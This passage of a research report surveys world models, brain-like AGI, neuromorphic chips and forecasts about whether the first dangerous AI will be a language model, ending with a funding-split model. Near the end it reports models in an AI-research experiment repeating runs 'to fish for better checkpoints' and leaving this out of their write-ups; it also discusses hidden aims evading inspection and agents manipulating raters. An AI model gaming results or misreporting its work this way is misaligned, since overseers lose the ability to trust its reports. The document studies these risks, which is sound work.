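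This could be a problem for sparse autoencoders, which give each feature one fixed direction. They might need many features to describe a single block's position, each valid for only part of the table. This is consistent with the earlier result from driving models, where a standard sparse autoencoder recovered much less about how a scene was changing than about the scene itself.

### Which safety methods transfer

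| Method | Video or 3D generator | Latent predictor alone | Agent that plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on real tasks | Yes, by checking its output | Only with an added network or planner | Yes, preferably in a simulator |
| Reading written reasoning | No | No | No, though people can inspect its plans |
| Sparse decomposition | Probably | Probably, with the problem of changing directions | Probably, on its world model |
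| Activation-to-English translation | No, as built | No, as built | No, as built |
| Training on human preferences | Yes, people can compare videos | Little for people to compare | Yes, to learn a cost, which the planner may exploit |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | Little use without a goal | Little use without a goal | Yes, by putting a fault in the cost |

Planning agents offer a possible substitute for reading a model's chain of thought. Each plan comes with the states the model predicts, and Tian and colleagues turned some of these back into pictures. A person could review a sequence of such pictures before letting an agent act, which would expose a plan that visibly involves something bad, such as locking the door on its owner.

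The film would not expose a plan that rests on a wrong prediction. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real picture would be, and the same was true of 95% of failing plans on the cube task. In these cases, the film would have shown the agent succeeding even though the plan failed.

Researchers can also train small networks to name what a latent predictor represents. With one such network, V-JEPA 2 predicted a cook's next action one second in advance, and its five best guesses included the correct action 39.7% of the time. This could help a monitor anticipate people's movements, but accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead, and the network can only choose from actions that people have already labelled.

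### What the companies have published

On its website, AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but the site does not describe any guardrails, tests or results. World Labs, Odyssey and Emulate appear to have published no comparable statement. They now sell tools for making scenes, and the lack of a safety statement will matter more as customers use those scenes to train agents.

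AMI says it wants to work in industrial control, robotics and healthcare. LeCun's approach is probably strongest there, because engineers already know many of the limits a machine must stay within and can install a separate cut-off that does not depend on the world model. The company promises to publish openly and release open-source software. Outsiders were able to run the planning and goal-picture experiments because the models were public.

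The same openness would let researchers test the guardrail claim directly. They could put a fragile object in a simulated robot's path, add a penalty for hitting it, and carry out the plan after each round of the search, as Tian and colleagues did. They would then count the plans that break the object even though the model predicted they were safe. If that number rose as the search continued, more planning would be making the agent less safe.

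## Brain-like algorithms and neuromorphic chips

The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to decide what it finds rewarding, much as the builders of LeCun's planner have to choose a cost function. Steven Byrnes's research is mostly about how to make that decision. Running a language model on a neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chip doesn't give it new goals, but some of these chips could make an AI harder to inspect or copy, and harder for a regulator to find.

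### A learner and its teacher

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He thinks this part produces useless signals at first, like a neural network with random weights, and learns all its skills within a lifetime. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It controls innate reflexes and sends the learning part rewards and other training signals. On this view, people and squirrels have similar learning parts, and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering parts reward it.

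An article in the magazine Asterisk explains the hardest part of the theory. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires will feel ashamed. The shame comes largely from the steering part, but that part has no concept of a colleague, and her genes could not have specified which neurons would come to represent one. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", each of which learns to predict one steering signal from activity in the learning part.

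Laughter is his best-developed example. Tickling a baby produces mild signs of danger with no real threat, and an innate circuit triggers laughter. An assessor learns which patterns of thought come just before laughing. As the child's ideas become more abstract, the assessor can connect the same circuit to a joke or an awkward silence.

An AI built this way would learn by reinforcement and plan with a learned world model, so Byrnes's worries about Silver and Sutton's agents apply to it too. The assessors would let its designers base rewards on what the system was thinking about, as well as on outside measurements such as heart rate.

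### Why the reward function matters most

The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has a huge influence on what the agent does. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would produce a program that was very good at losing. Small differences in wording can also hide a serious problem. For example, a programmer may intend to penalise lying, but the penalty only applies when something detects the lie, so the agent learns from a penalty for getting caught.

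Byrnes does not expect a good upbringing to make up for a bad reward function. In January 2026 he revised his introductory series, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* includes a new argument for this view. Programmers can choose an AI's "childhood environment", but an AI that keeps learning will eventually settle into whatever habits suit it in the real world. He compares it to someone who grows up, moves to a distant city and drops the habits their parents taught them.

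He expects developers to give the AI curiosity, because the AI probably won't learn well without it, and a commercial goal such as increasing a bank balance. They could leave out sympathy and guilt and still get a capable system. His evidence is that some sociopaths are highly intelligent and can explain ethics correctly without being moved by it. Researchers have studied artificial curiosity for years, so he thinks a competent team might build a good enough steering part in a few attempts, but nobody knows how to build one that would make the AI kind.

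The existence of sociopaths shows that intelligence is possible without much sympathy. It is weaker evidence about what developers will build by default, because companies want products customers can trust. They will try to train for that, though Byrnes would still expect the resulting good behaviour to be an act.

### What he wants funders to support

Byrnes rates eight research programmes out of five stars. One of those he gives five stars is to work out how human social instincts arise. He says neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on how rewards change the brain, but almost none on how the brain calculates the reward. Researchers would look for the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that make another person's happiness rewarding, then see whether engineers could build something similar.

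The January revision added reward function design as the eighth programme. Byrnes says a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He rates this programme four stars, or five when the work is aimed at alignment. *Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless.

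Another five-star programme concerns concepts that break down in unusual cases. Developers could use labelled examples to teach an AI what "helpful" means, then reward it for being helpful. But the examples don't settle whether it would be helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of a false belief, and an AI with new powers would meet many such cases. Byrnes says he has no great ideas for solving the problem.

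He has made more progress on social instincts. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two rewards he thinks people have. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Approval Reward applies when the friend is thinking about you, and over time it produces pride in being honest or helpful. He would not give an AI the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering.

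Copying these rewards into an AI could fail if the AI leaves people out of the group it sympathises with, or includes teddy bears and spends resources on their welfare. Approval Reward might also depend on the risk of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. An AI clever enough to be sure it would never be caught might not feel that restraint. He counters that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can manipulate. He went back and forth on this for a long time.

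*Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals, whose behaviour is acceptable to almost everyone almost all the time. That standard is reasonable for a colleague, but much less reassuring for a system that thousands of companies might run at once, or that could do irreversible damage by behaving badly once.

### Is the brain really like this?

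Byrnes acknowledges that his safety work depends on his neuroscience. One of his eight programmes, rated three stars, is to check whether his account of the brain is right. If it isn't, he thinks people should discard the rest of the series.

The most disputed claim is that the cortex learns from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says he isn't sure whether this is a mainstream view. *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development* (1997) supports the claim, arguing that experience builds most of the cortex's specialised structure. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Some developmental scientists reject the division between innate and learned behaviour, since every trait develops through both genes and experience.

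One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that some neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything. Byrnes asked whether waves of spontaneous activity in the retina could have trained those neurons. The reader answered that blocking the waves badly disrupts the visual cortex. That finding fits Byrnes's theory at least as well as the reader's, because it suggests that the cortex needs something to learn from even before the eyes open.

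The dispute matters for safety because people's concern for one another might depend partly on circuits built into the cortex. If so, engineers who copied only the reward function would not reproduce that concern. Another commenter suggested that children may absorb much of their morality from the surrounding culture without being rewarded for it. In that case, an AI's upbringing would matter more than Byrnes thinks. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

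Some evidence supports Byrnes's theory. Asterisk cites a 2023 mouse study that found an unusually large share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory predicts the most specialised circuitry. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that respond to loneliness. These results show that the steering regions are complicated and affect social behaviour, but they fall far short of showing that those regions are the source of all human kindness. According to Asterisk, a proper test would require large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

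### Monty and active inference

The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit based on Jeff Hawkins's theories of the cortex, already has a working system called Monty. As *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes it, sensor modules turn raw data into a common format, learning modules build models of objects, and a motor system carries out movements. The modules exchange descriptions of features and their positions, such as a curved edge just below a cup's handle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty updates only the part of a model for the place it is sensing, and that it needs less computation than comparable deep networks, especially when choosing where to look next.

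Monty's messages should be easier to read than a deep network's activations because they refer to places and features. Hawkins has argued that machines like Monty need not be dangerous, because a cortex models the world but has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. The danger depends on what supplies the goals, as it does with a world model.

The project's own safety case is based on openness. In Thousand Brains Project's *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a team member says that publishing the code makes the work transparent and helps prevent a few organisations from controlling it. Publication lets outsiders look for faults, but it also lets anyone add whatever goals they like. The team member adds that Monty is still far from having worrying abilities. The team was still taking questions about how Monty would acquire abstract thought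 and planning at a public session in December 2025, Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025).

Stanhope AI, a London company co-founded by the neuroscientists Rosalyn Moran and Karl Friston, uses active inference. This is Friston's theory that brains act to make their observations match their expectations. In place of a reward, an active-inference agent has preferred observations, written as probabilities. It chooses the plan with the lowest

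G = −E[ln p(o)] − (expected information gain)

where p(o) is how strongly it prefers outcome o. Suppose a delivery drone gives arriving a preference of 0.9 and not arriving 0.1. A direct flight that arrives 80% of the time and teaches it nothing scores 0.54. A scouting flight that arrives only 70% of the time scores 0.76, but if it also yields 0.5 units of information, its total is 0.26 and the drone goes scouting. Curiosity is part of the formula, whereas in Byrnes's picture a designer has to add it.

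Stanhope promotes its systems as explainable, since the agent's beliefs and preferences are explicit parts of the model. The claim is plausible for a drone with a few dozen variables, but it gets harder to defend as a system learns its own concepts. The designer also still has to choose the preferences, and writing "people are well" as a probability is no easier than writing it as a reward.

### How neuromorphic chips compute

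Ordinary processors spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and the circuits that do arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips put memory and computation close together, and many of them compute only when a signal arrives.

On a spiking chip, each artificial neuron builds up charge, gradually leaks it, and sends a pulse when the charge passes a threshold. For example, a neuron might keep 90% of its charge from one step to the next, gain 0.4 from each incoming pulse, and fire at 1. Pulses at three steps in a row bring its charge to 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, so it fires. Without the second pulse, the charge reaches only 0.72 and the neuron doesn't fire. The timing of pulses therefore carries information, and neurons that aren't firing use very little energy.

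An analogue chip stores each weight as a physical property, usually how easily a component conducts electricity. To multiply by the weights, it applies voltages V and measures the current that comes out:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

If two components on a shared wire have conductances of 3 and 4 and receive voltages of 0.2 and 0.5, the total current in the wire is 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6. Each component does a multiplication and the wire adds the results, so a grid of a million components can do a million multiplications in a single step. The answers are approximate because components vary and their conductance drifts over time.

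In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's spiking chip, Loihi 2. In preliminary measurements, the adapted model used half as much energy as transformer language models on a small graphics processor and produced text up to three times as fast. Because both the model and the chip differed, the gains cannot be attributed to the chip alone.

The energy savings are far larger on tasks that suit the hardware. Elvin Hajizada and colleagues, also in 2025, used Loihi 2 to learn new objects from a few examples. The chip used 0.05 millijoules, while the best alternative on a small graphics processor used 281, about 5,600 times as much. This was a small recognition task, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio for a general agent. Nathan Leroux and colleagues projected similarly large savings for the attention step in language models that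 year, but their figure came from simulating an analogue design.

A brain-like AGI wouldn't need any of these chips. Byrnes notes that a computer using 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would use about $2 of electricity an hour, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If someone discovered the right algorithm, ordinary processors would probably be cheap enough to run it.

### When a system can't be copied

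Loihi 2 is digital, so engineers can in principle read its stored values and copy them exactly. For an analogue chip, developers usually train the network on an ordinary computer first and keep that version, so safety researchers can study it and then check that the chip behaves the same way.

When a network learns on an analogue chip, training adapts its weights to the quirks of that particular device, and the same weights may not work on another. Geoffrey Hinton called this "mortal computation" in 2022, because what the network has learned is lost when the hardware fails.

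Much current safety research relies on exact copies of a model. Researchers save a model before an experiment, run thousands of tests in parallel, or change one activation and compare the result with an untouched version. With a mortal system, they would have only one device, and the tests might alter it. They could see its internal activity only where the designers had added circuits to measure it.

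Hinton suggests passing on the knowledge by training a second system to imitate the first one's outputs. Researchers could make the second system digital and inspect it instead of the original. But imitation copies only behaviour, so if the original had a hidden aim that had never affected its outputs, the digital version could lack that aim and pass an inspection the original would have failed.

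Mortality would also have a safety benefit, since an AI that can't be copied can't escape by sending its weights to another computer. But an AI that can't be copied would be a poor product. A company can train a digital model once and sell it to millions of people, and Hinton later described easy copying as a great advantage of digital minds. Developers therefore have a strong incentive not to build the kind of system that would be hardest to interpret.

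### Rules that count computing power

Some laws impose extra duties if a model's training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. An energy-saving chip doesn't necessarily change that number, but it reduces the electricity and cooling a developer needs, which would make secret projects harder to find. Reaching Oak Lab's 20-watt goal would have the same effect. Spiking and analogue chips also make operations harder to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include those that silent neurons skip and how many to assign to a current flowing through a wire.

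A more efficient algorithm is a bigger problem, because it lowers the count itself. In 2020 the researcher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so a system that learned at that rate for the length of a childhood would use

10¹⁵ × 5.7 × 10⁸ = 5.7 × 10²³ operations

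This total is about 6% of the 10²⁵-operation threshold at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. Carlsmith's range was wide, and at 10¹⁷ operations a second the total would be almost six times the threshold. In recent notes, Byrnes assumes that the true requirement is very low and that governments would struggle to track training runs even if they tried.

### Which methods transfer, and how near the systems are

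| Method | Brain-like AGI on ordinary chips | Language model on a digital neuromorphic chip | Network trained on one analogue device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on real tasks | Yes, but the results expire as it learns | Yes | Yes, one device at a time |
| Reading written reasoning | No, unless it thinks in words | Yes | Only if it is a language model |
| Sparse decomposition | Unknown | Yes, if researchers can record its activity | Only where the chip can measure activity |
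| Activation-to-English translation | No, as built | Probably, after adapting the translator | No, as built |
| Training on human preferences | Yes, but a capable agent could manipulate the raters | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | Yes, by changing the reward | Yes | Yes, but nobody could copy them exactly |

In his January revision, Byrnes explains why he doesn't expect interpretability alone to make a brain-like AGI safe. Some of the AI's knowledge might be hard to put into words, like the instincts of a good salesperson. Even if researchers could understand any single concept, there would be millions, and the AI would keep changing them. A company that paused its AI for inspection could also lose business to one that didn't.

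Researchers can already test some of his ideas on small agents. For example, they could train two groups in the same simulated world, give one group a version of Sympathy Reward, and see which agents help a stranger when they have to give something up to do so. As with Silver's simulations, researchers would learn more from a bad result than from a good one.

On public evidence, none of these systems is close to general intelligence. Monty recognises objects, and the Thousand Brains Project names robotics as its most natural use. Intel's largest neuromorphic machine, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Intel compared it to an owl's brain in 2024, but it can't do most of what an owl does. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent version of brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could take less time or more. The main missing piece is the learning algorithm, which he hopes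 researchers will be slow to find.

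## The chance that the first dangerous AI is not a language model

The first AI able to cause a catastrophe that people cannot stop will probably come from a company that makes language models today, but it may not be a language model itself. A rough estimate is a 30% chance that it belongs to an alternative paradigm, including a 10% chance that an outside laboratory builds it. The rest of the 30% covers language-model companies, which could transform their own systems or use them to invent something new.

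### Four outcomes

A hedge is safety work meant to be useful if the first dangerous AI is not a language model. Its value depends on how that AI comes about.

| Outcome | What happens | What a hedge would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Language models as they are | Developers scale up today's recipe | Very little |
| Absorption | The same developers add far more RL, continual learning and world models | A lot, if it covers the parts they add |
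| A successor | Language models doing AI research invent a new paradigm | It depends on whether anyone has studied something similar |
| An outside laboratory | A company such as Ineffable or AMI Labs gets there first | The most, if the company uses the work |

In the case of absorption, there is no sharp point at which a system stops being a language model. Research on why reward-trained agents serve their graders would become useful well before a system had clearly stopped being one, but research on analogue chips might never be needed.

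Aligning language models also becomes more valuable if they design their successor. Safety research on alternatives to language models might then have only months to be useful.

### The case for language models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, gives the same tasks to models and to skilled people. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. If that continued, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

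The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour estimate could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours.

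*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Early models could therefore multiply their time horizons without improving much. This doesn't explain the recent gains, which are at time horizons well above that range.

Language models have also produced new mathematics. The Decoder reported that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

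A third piece of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it has had any RL. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

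The change may have more mundane explanations. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output.

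Even if gw is right, pretraining had not reached its limit. Sara Hooker argued in February that the industry was nearing saturation, and Cotra and Denain date the change to the same month.

Models are less impressive at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

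Language models do worst on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. This is a good reason to doubt that today's methods will be enough, but the companies already using these methods are also the best placed to change them.

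### Absorption has begun

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from one larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining.

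OpenAI's chief scientist, however, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that later methods mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, a model like o3 is still a language model in the sense that matters here. A higher score after RL doesn't show that the abilities behind it came from RL, because RL could be bringing out abilities that the model already had from pretraining.

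Safety policy could push developers further towards RL. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, but Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out the RL stage. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own. Such a limit could therefore make the first dangerous AI less like a language model.

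Continual learning may be harder to add to language models. Steven Byrnes expects that a language model fine-tuned on its own conclusions would reinforce its mistakes and gradually get worse. In the simplest case, where the model trains on faithful samples of its own output, it would learn nothing, because it already predicts them as well as anything could. But developers could have many copies run experiments or work with people, then train the next model on the checked results. The system would then accumulate knowledge even if no single copy learned while in use.

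### What the alternatives' advocates argue

David Silver and Richard Sutton think imitation limits a system to what people already believe. They write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained it in Newtonian terms. To do better, either system would have needed to make predictions, act on them and observe the results. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen.

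Yann LeCun's argument concerns the amount of information in text. In his lectures he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. He concludes that text alone cannot lead to human-level intelligence. The calculation shows that video is plentiful, but much of what a child sees is repetitive, and a byte of text may contain far more useful information than a byte of video.

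Byrnes points out that people invented language, mathematics and technology without a teacher, and he doubts that a language model could build up knowledge in the same open-ended way. He accepts that language models will keep improving, but notes that chess engines also keep improving and have not become general.

### Their predictions so far

Several of these advocates' claims about language models are now old enough to check.

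| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text alone would learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Wrong. Language models soon answered such questions |
| LeCun, 2023: errors build up with every token, so long answers will fail | Wrong in practice |
| Silver and Sutton, 2025: progress from human data alone is slowing | Right at OpenAI until early 2026, then wrong on the loss figures |
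| Silver and Sutton, 2025: human data cannot supply new theorems | Unclear. Language models have found new theorems, but with the help of RL |
| Byrnes: language models will plateau | He has withdrawn the word, and now says they will stay weaker than people in some respects |
| Byrnes, 2026: they struggle more as they move further from what people have already done | Mixed. New proofs count against it, and poor research judgement supports it |

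LeCun's argument about errors was mathematical. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of making a mistake on each token, the chance that a 100,000-token answer is correct is about 0.005%. This calculation assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Current models can run their code, see it fail and fix it, so they can complete long tasks despite making many errors.

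Given this record, confident claims about what language models will never do deserve little weight. The advocates could still be right about what remains untested, especially whether language models can learn continuously or open up whole new fields. Their revised predictions are also harder to test, because a system could be "weaker in some respects" and already be dangerous.

No alternative system appears to have beaten the best language models on a general task in 2026. World models have had their successes in video, robot control and simulated mazes. A network described in Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's 2025 paper *Less is More* came close. With only 7 million parameters, it solved 45% of a well-known set of visual puzzles, more than several large language models did at the time. But she trained it specifically on puzzles of that type, and it could do nothing else.

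This absence is weak evidence about the long run, because most of the companies are less than a year old, but it is stronger evidence about the next year or two. To overtake language models by 2028, a laboratory would have to go from no general results to the front of the field in less time than OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Could language models invent their successor?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most direct test. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them for a new method of training language models after pretraining. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

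On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. That share fell to 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training and excluding gains made outside the task's rules. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

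Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without saying so, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither matched the original, so both coming up with an idea and implementing it were difficult.

AI does better when it can try many small changes and get a quick score for each. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 and raised the score of a later training stage from 48.0% to 69.4%. But the ideas usually stopped improving early in the search. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Earlier AI models mostly adjusted the length of training, while Fable introduced new ideas.

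These experiments suggest that AI could speed up its own development without finding a new paradigm. A new paradigm usually performs worse than the established one at first, as neural networks did for decades, so a search that keeps only the best-scoring methods would discard it. Recognising that a poor early result is promising takes research judgement, and language models are still weak at that.

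Evidence from inside Anthropic more strongly supports rapid change. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

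Outsiders cannot properly check this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Progress could still slow if computing power is scarce, or if some algorithms only emerge at larger scales and developers cannot build larger systems. An alternative to large language models might well be such an algorithm. Having enough chips to test ideas would then help more than having millions of automated researchers.

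### Surveys, forecasts and prices

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence with 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling, though the result is often quoted as evidence against language models, and much of the progress since then has come from adding reinforcement learning. Respondents could have given this answer whether they expected language models to absorb the alternatives or expected LeCun's approach to replace language models.

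One Alignment Forum author estimates a 50–90% chance that the first AI capable of taking control will be a language model with added memory and planning. The author calls this estimate uncertain, but it is one of the few forecasts that directly address whether such an AI will be a language model.

Most forecasts are about timing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring an AI that a company would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their forecasts rely most on METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has already sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of that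 by November.

Such forecasts can move in either direction. In January, Cotra expected a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure was 27 hours. METR had switched to harder tasks, so the two figures are only loosely comparable, but her original guess looks better now than in March.

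Company valuations provide another rough estimate. AMI Labs, Ineffable and Odyssey are together valued at about $11 billion, or 0.6% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. Assuming the same dilution and 20% annual return as in the earlier calculation for AMI Labs, this implies about an 8% chance that one of them becomes as valuable as Anthropic.

That 8% is the chance of a commercial success, and the estimate should be lower if investors also expect partial successes. We can infer even less from prices about the other three outcomes, because Anthropic's shareholders could profit whether the company scales language models, transforms them or uses them to invent a successor. A billion-dollar investment can also change the odds by paying for experiments that would not otherwise happen.

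The 10% estimate for an outside laboratory depends mainly on timing. Suppose there is a 70% chance that dangerous AI arrives by the end of 2030. An outsider would then have to be faster than Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be, so 4% seems reasonable. If it arrives later, new paradigms have time to mature and language models have shown some lasting weakness, so 25% is more plausible:

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 25% = 10.3%

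A reasonable split of the remaining 90% is 20% for language models as they are, 50% for absorption and 20% for a successor. Absorption gets the most because developers are already doing it and have strong commercial reasons to fix what their models do badly. If a fifth of the absorption cases end with a system that gets most of its ability from something other than human text, and half of the successors are not language models, the total for alternative paradigms is

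10% + (0.2 × 50%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 30%

Someone who shares Byrnes's doubts about language models would assign a much higher probability to an outside laboratory building the first dangerous AI. That probability would be below 5% for anyone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues about 2027, though they could still expect language models to invent their successor soon afterwards.

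## How large a hedge should be

The share of safety money that goes to alternatives can be smaller than the chance that an alternative paradigm produces the first dangerous AI, because research on language models partly carries over to other systems. In a simple model where that chance is 30%, the best share for alternatives is 22% if language-model work keeps a tenth of its value under another paradigm, and zero if it keeps three-tenths.

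### A model of the split

In this illustrative model, a funder with a budget of 1 spends x on safety research for language models and the rest, 1 − x, on alternatives. An alternative comes first with probability p. The transfer rate, t, is the value of a dollar of language-model work under an alternative paradigm, as a fraction of the value of a dollar spent directly on that paradigm.

If a language model comes first, the useful work is x. If an alternative comes first, the useful work is the direct spending plus whatever carries over, 1 − x + tx. Returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of useful work improves the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by the same amount. The funder therefore chooses x to maximise

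(1 − p) ln x + p ln(1 − x + tx)

Moving a little money towards language models raises the first term and lowers the second. At the best split the two effects cancel:

(1 − p) / x = p(1 − t) / (1 − x + tx)

Solving this gives x = (1 − p)/(1 − t), so the alternatives' share is

1 − x = (p − t) / (1 − t)

when p is greater than t, and zero otherwise.

The cut-off arises because, at the best split, the useful work on alternatives, including what carries over from language models, adds up to exactly p. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.1, the funder spends 78% of the budget on language models, which contributes about 8% to the alternatives, and direct spending of 22% brings the total to 30%. With t = 0.3, spending the whole budget on language models already contributes 30%.

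| Chance an alternative comes first | t = 0.05 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 16% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 26% | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 47% | 44% | 29% | 0 |

A funder can also start from a share and work out the probability that would justify it. Giving 10% to alternatives is right if p, the chance of an alternative coming first, equals 0.1 + 0.9t. That is 19% if t is 0.1, and 37% if t is 0.3.

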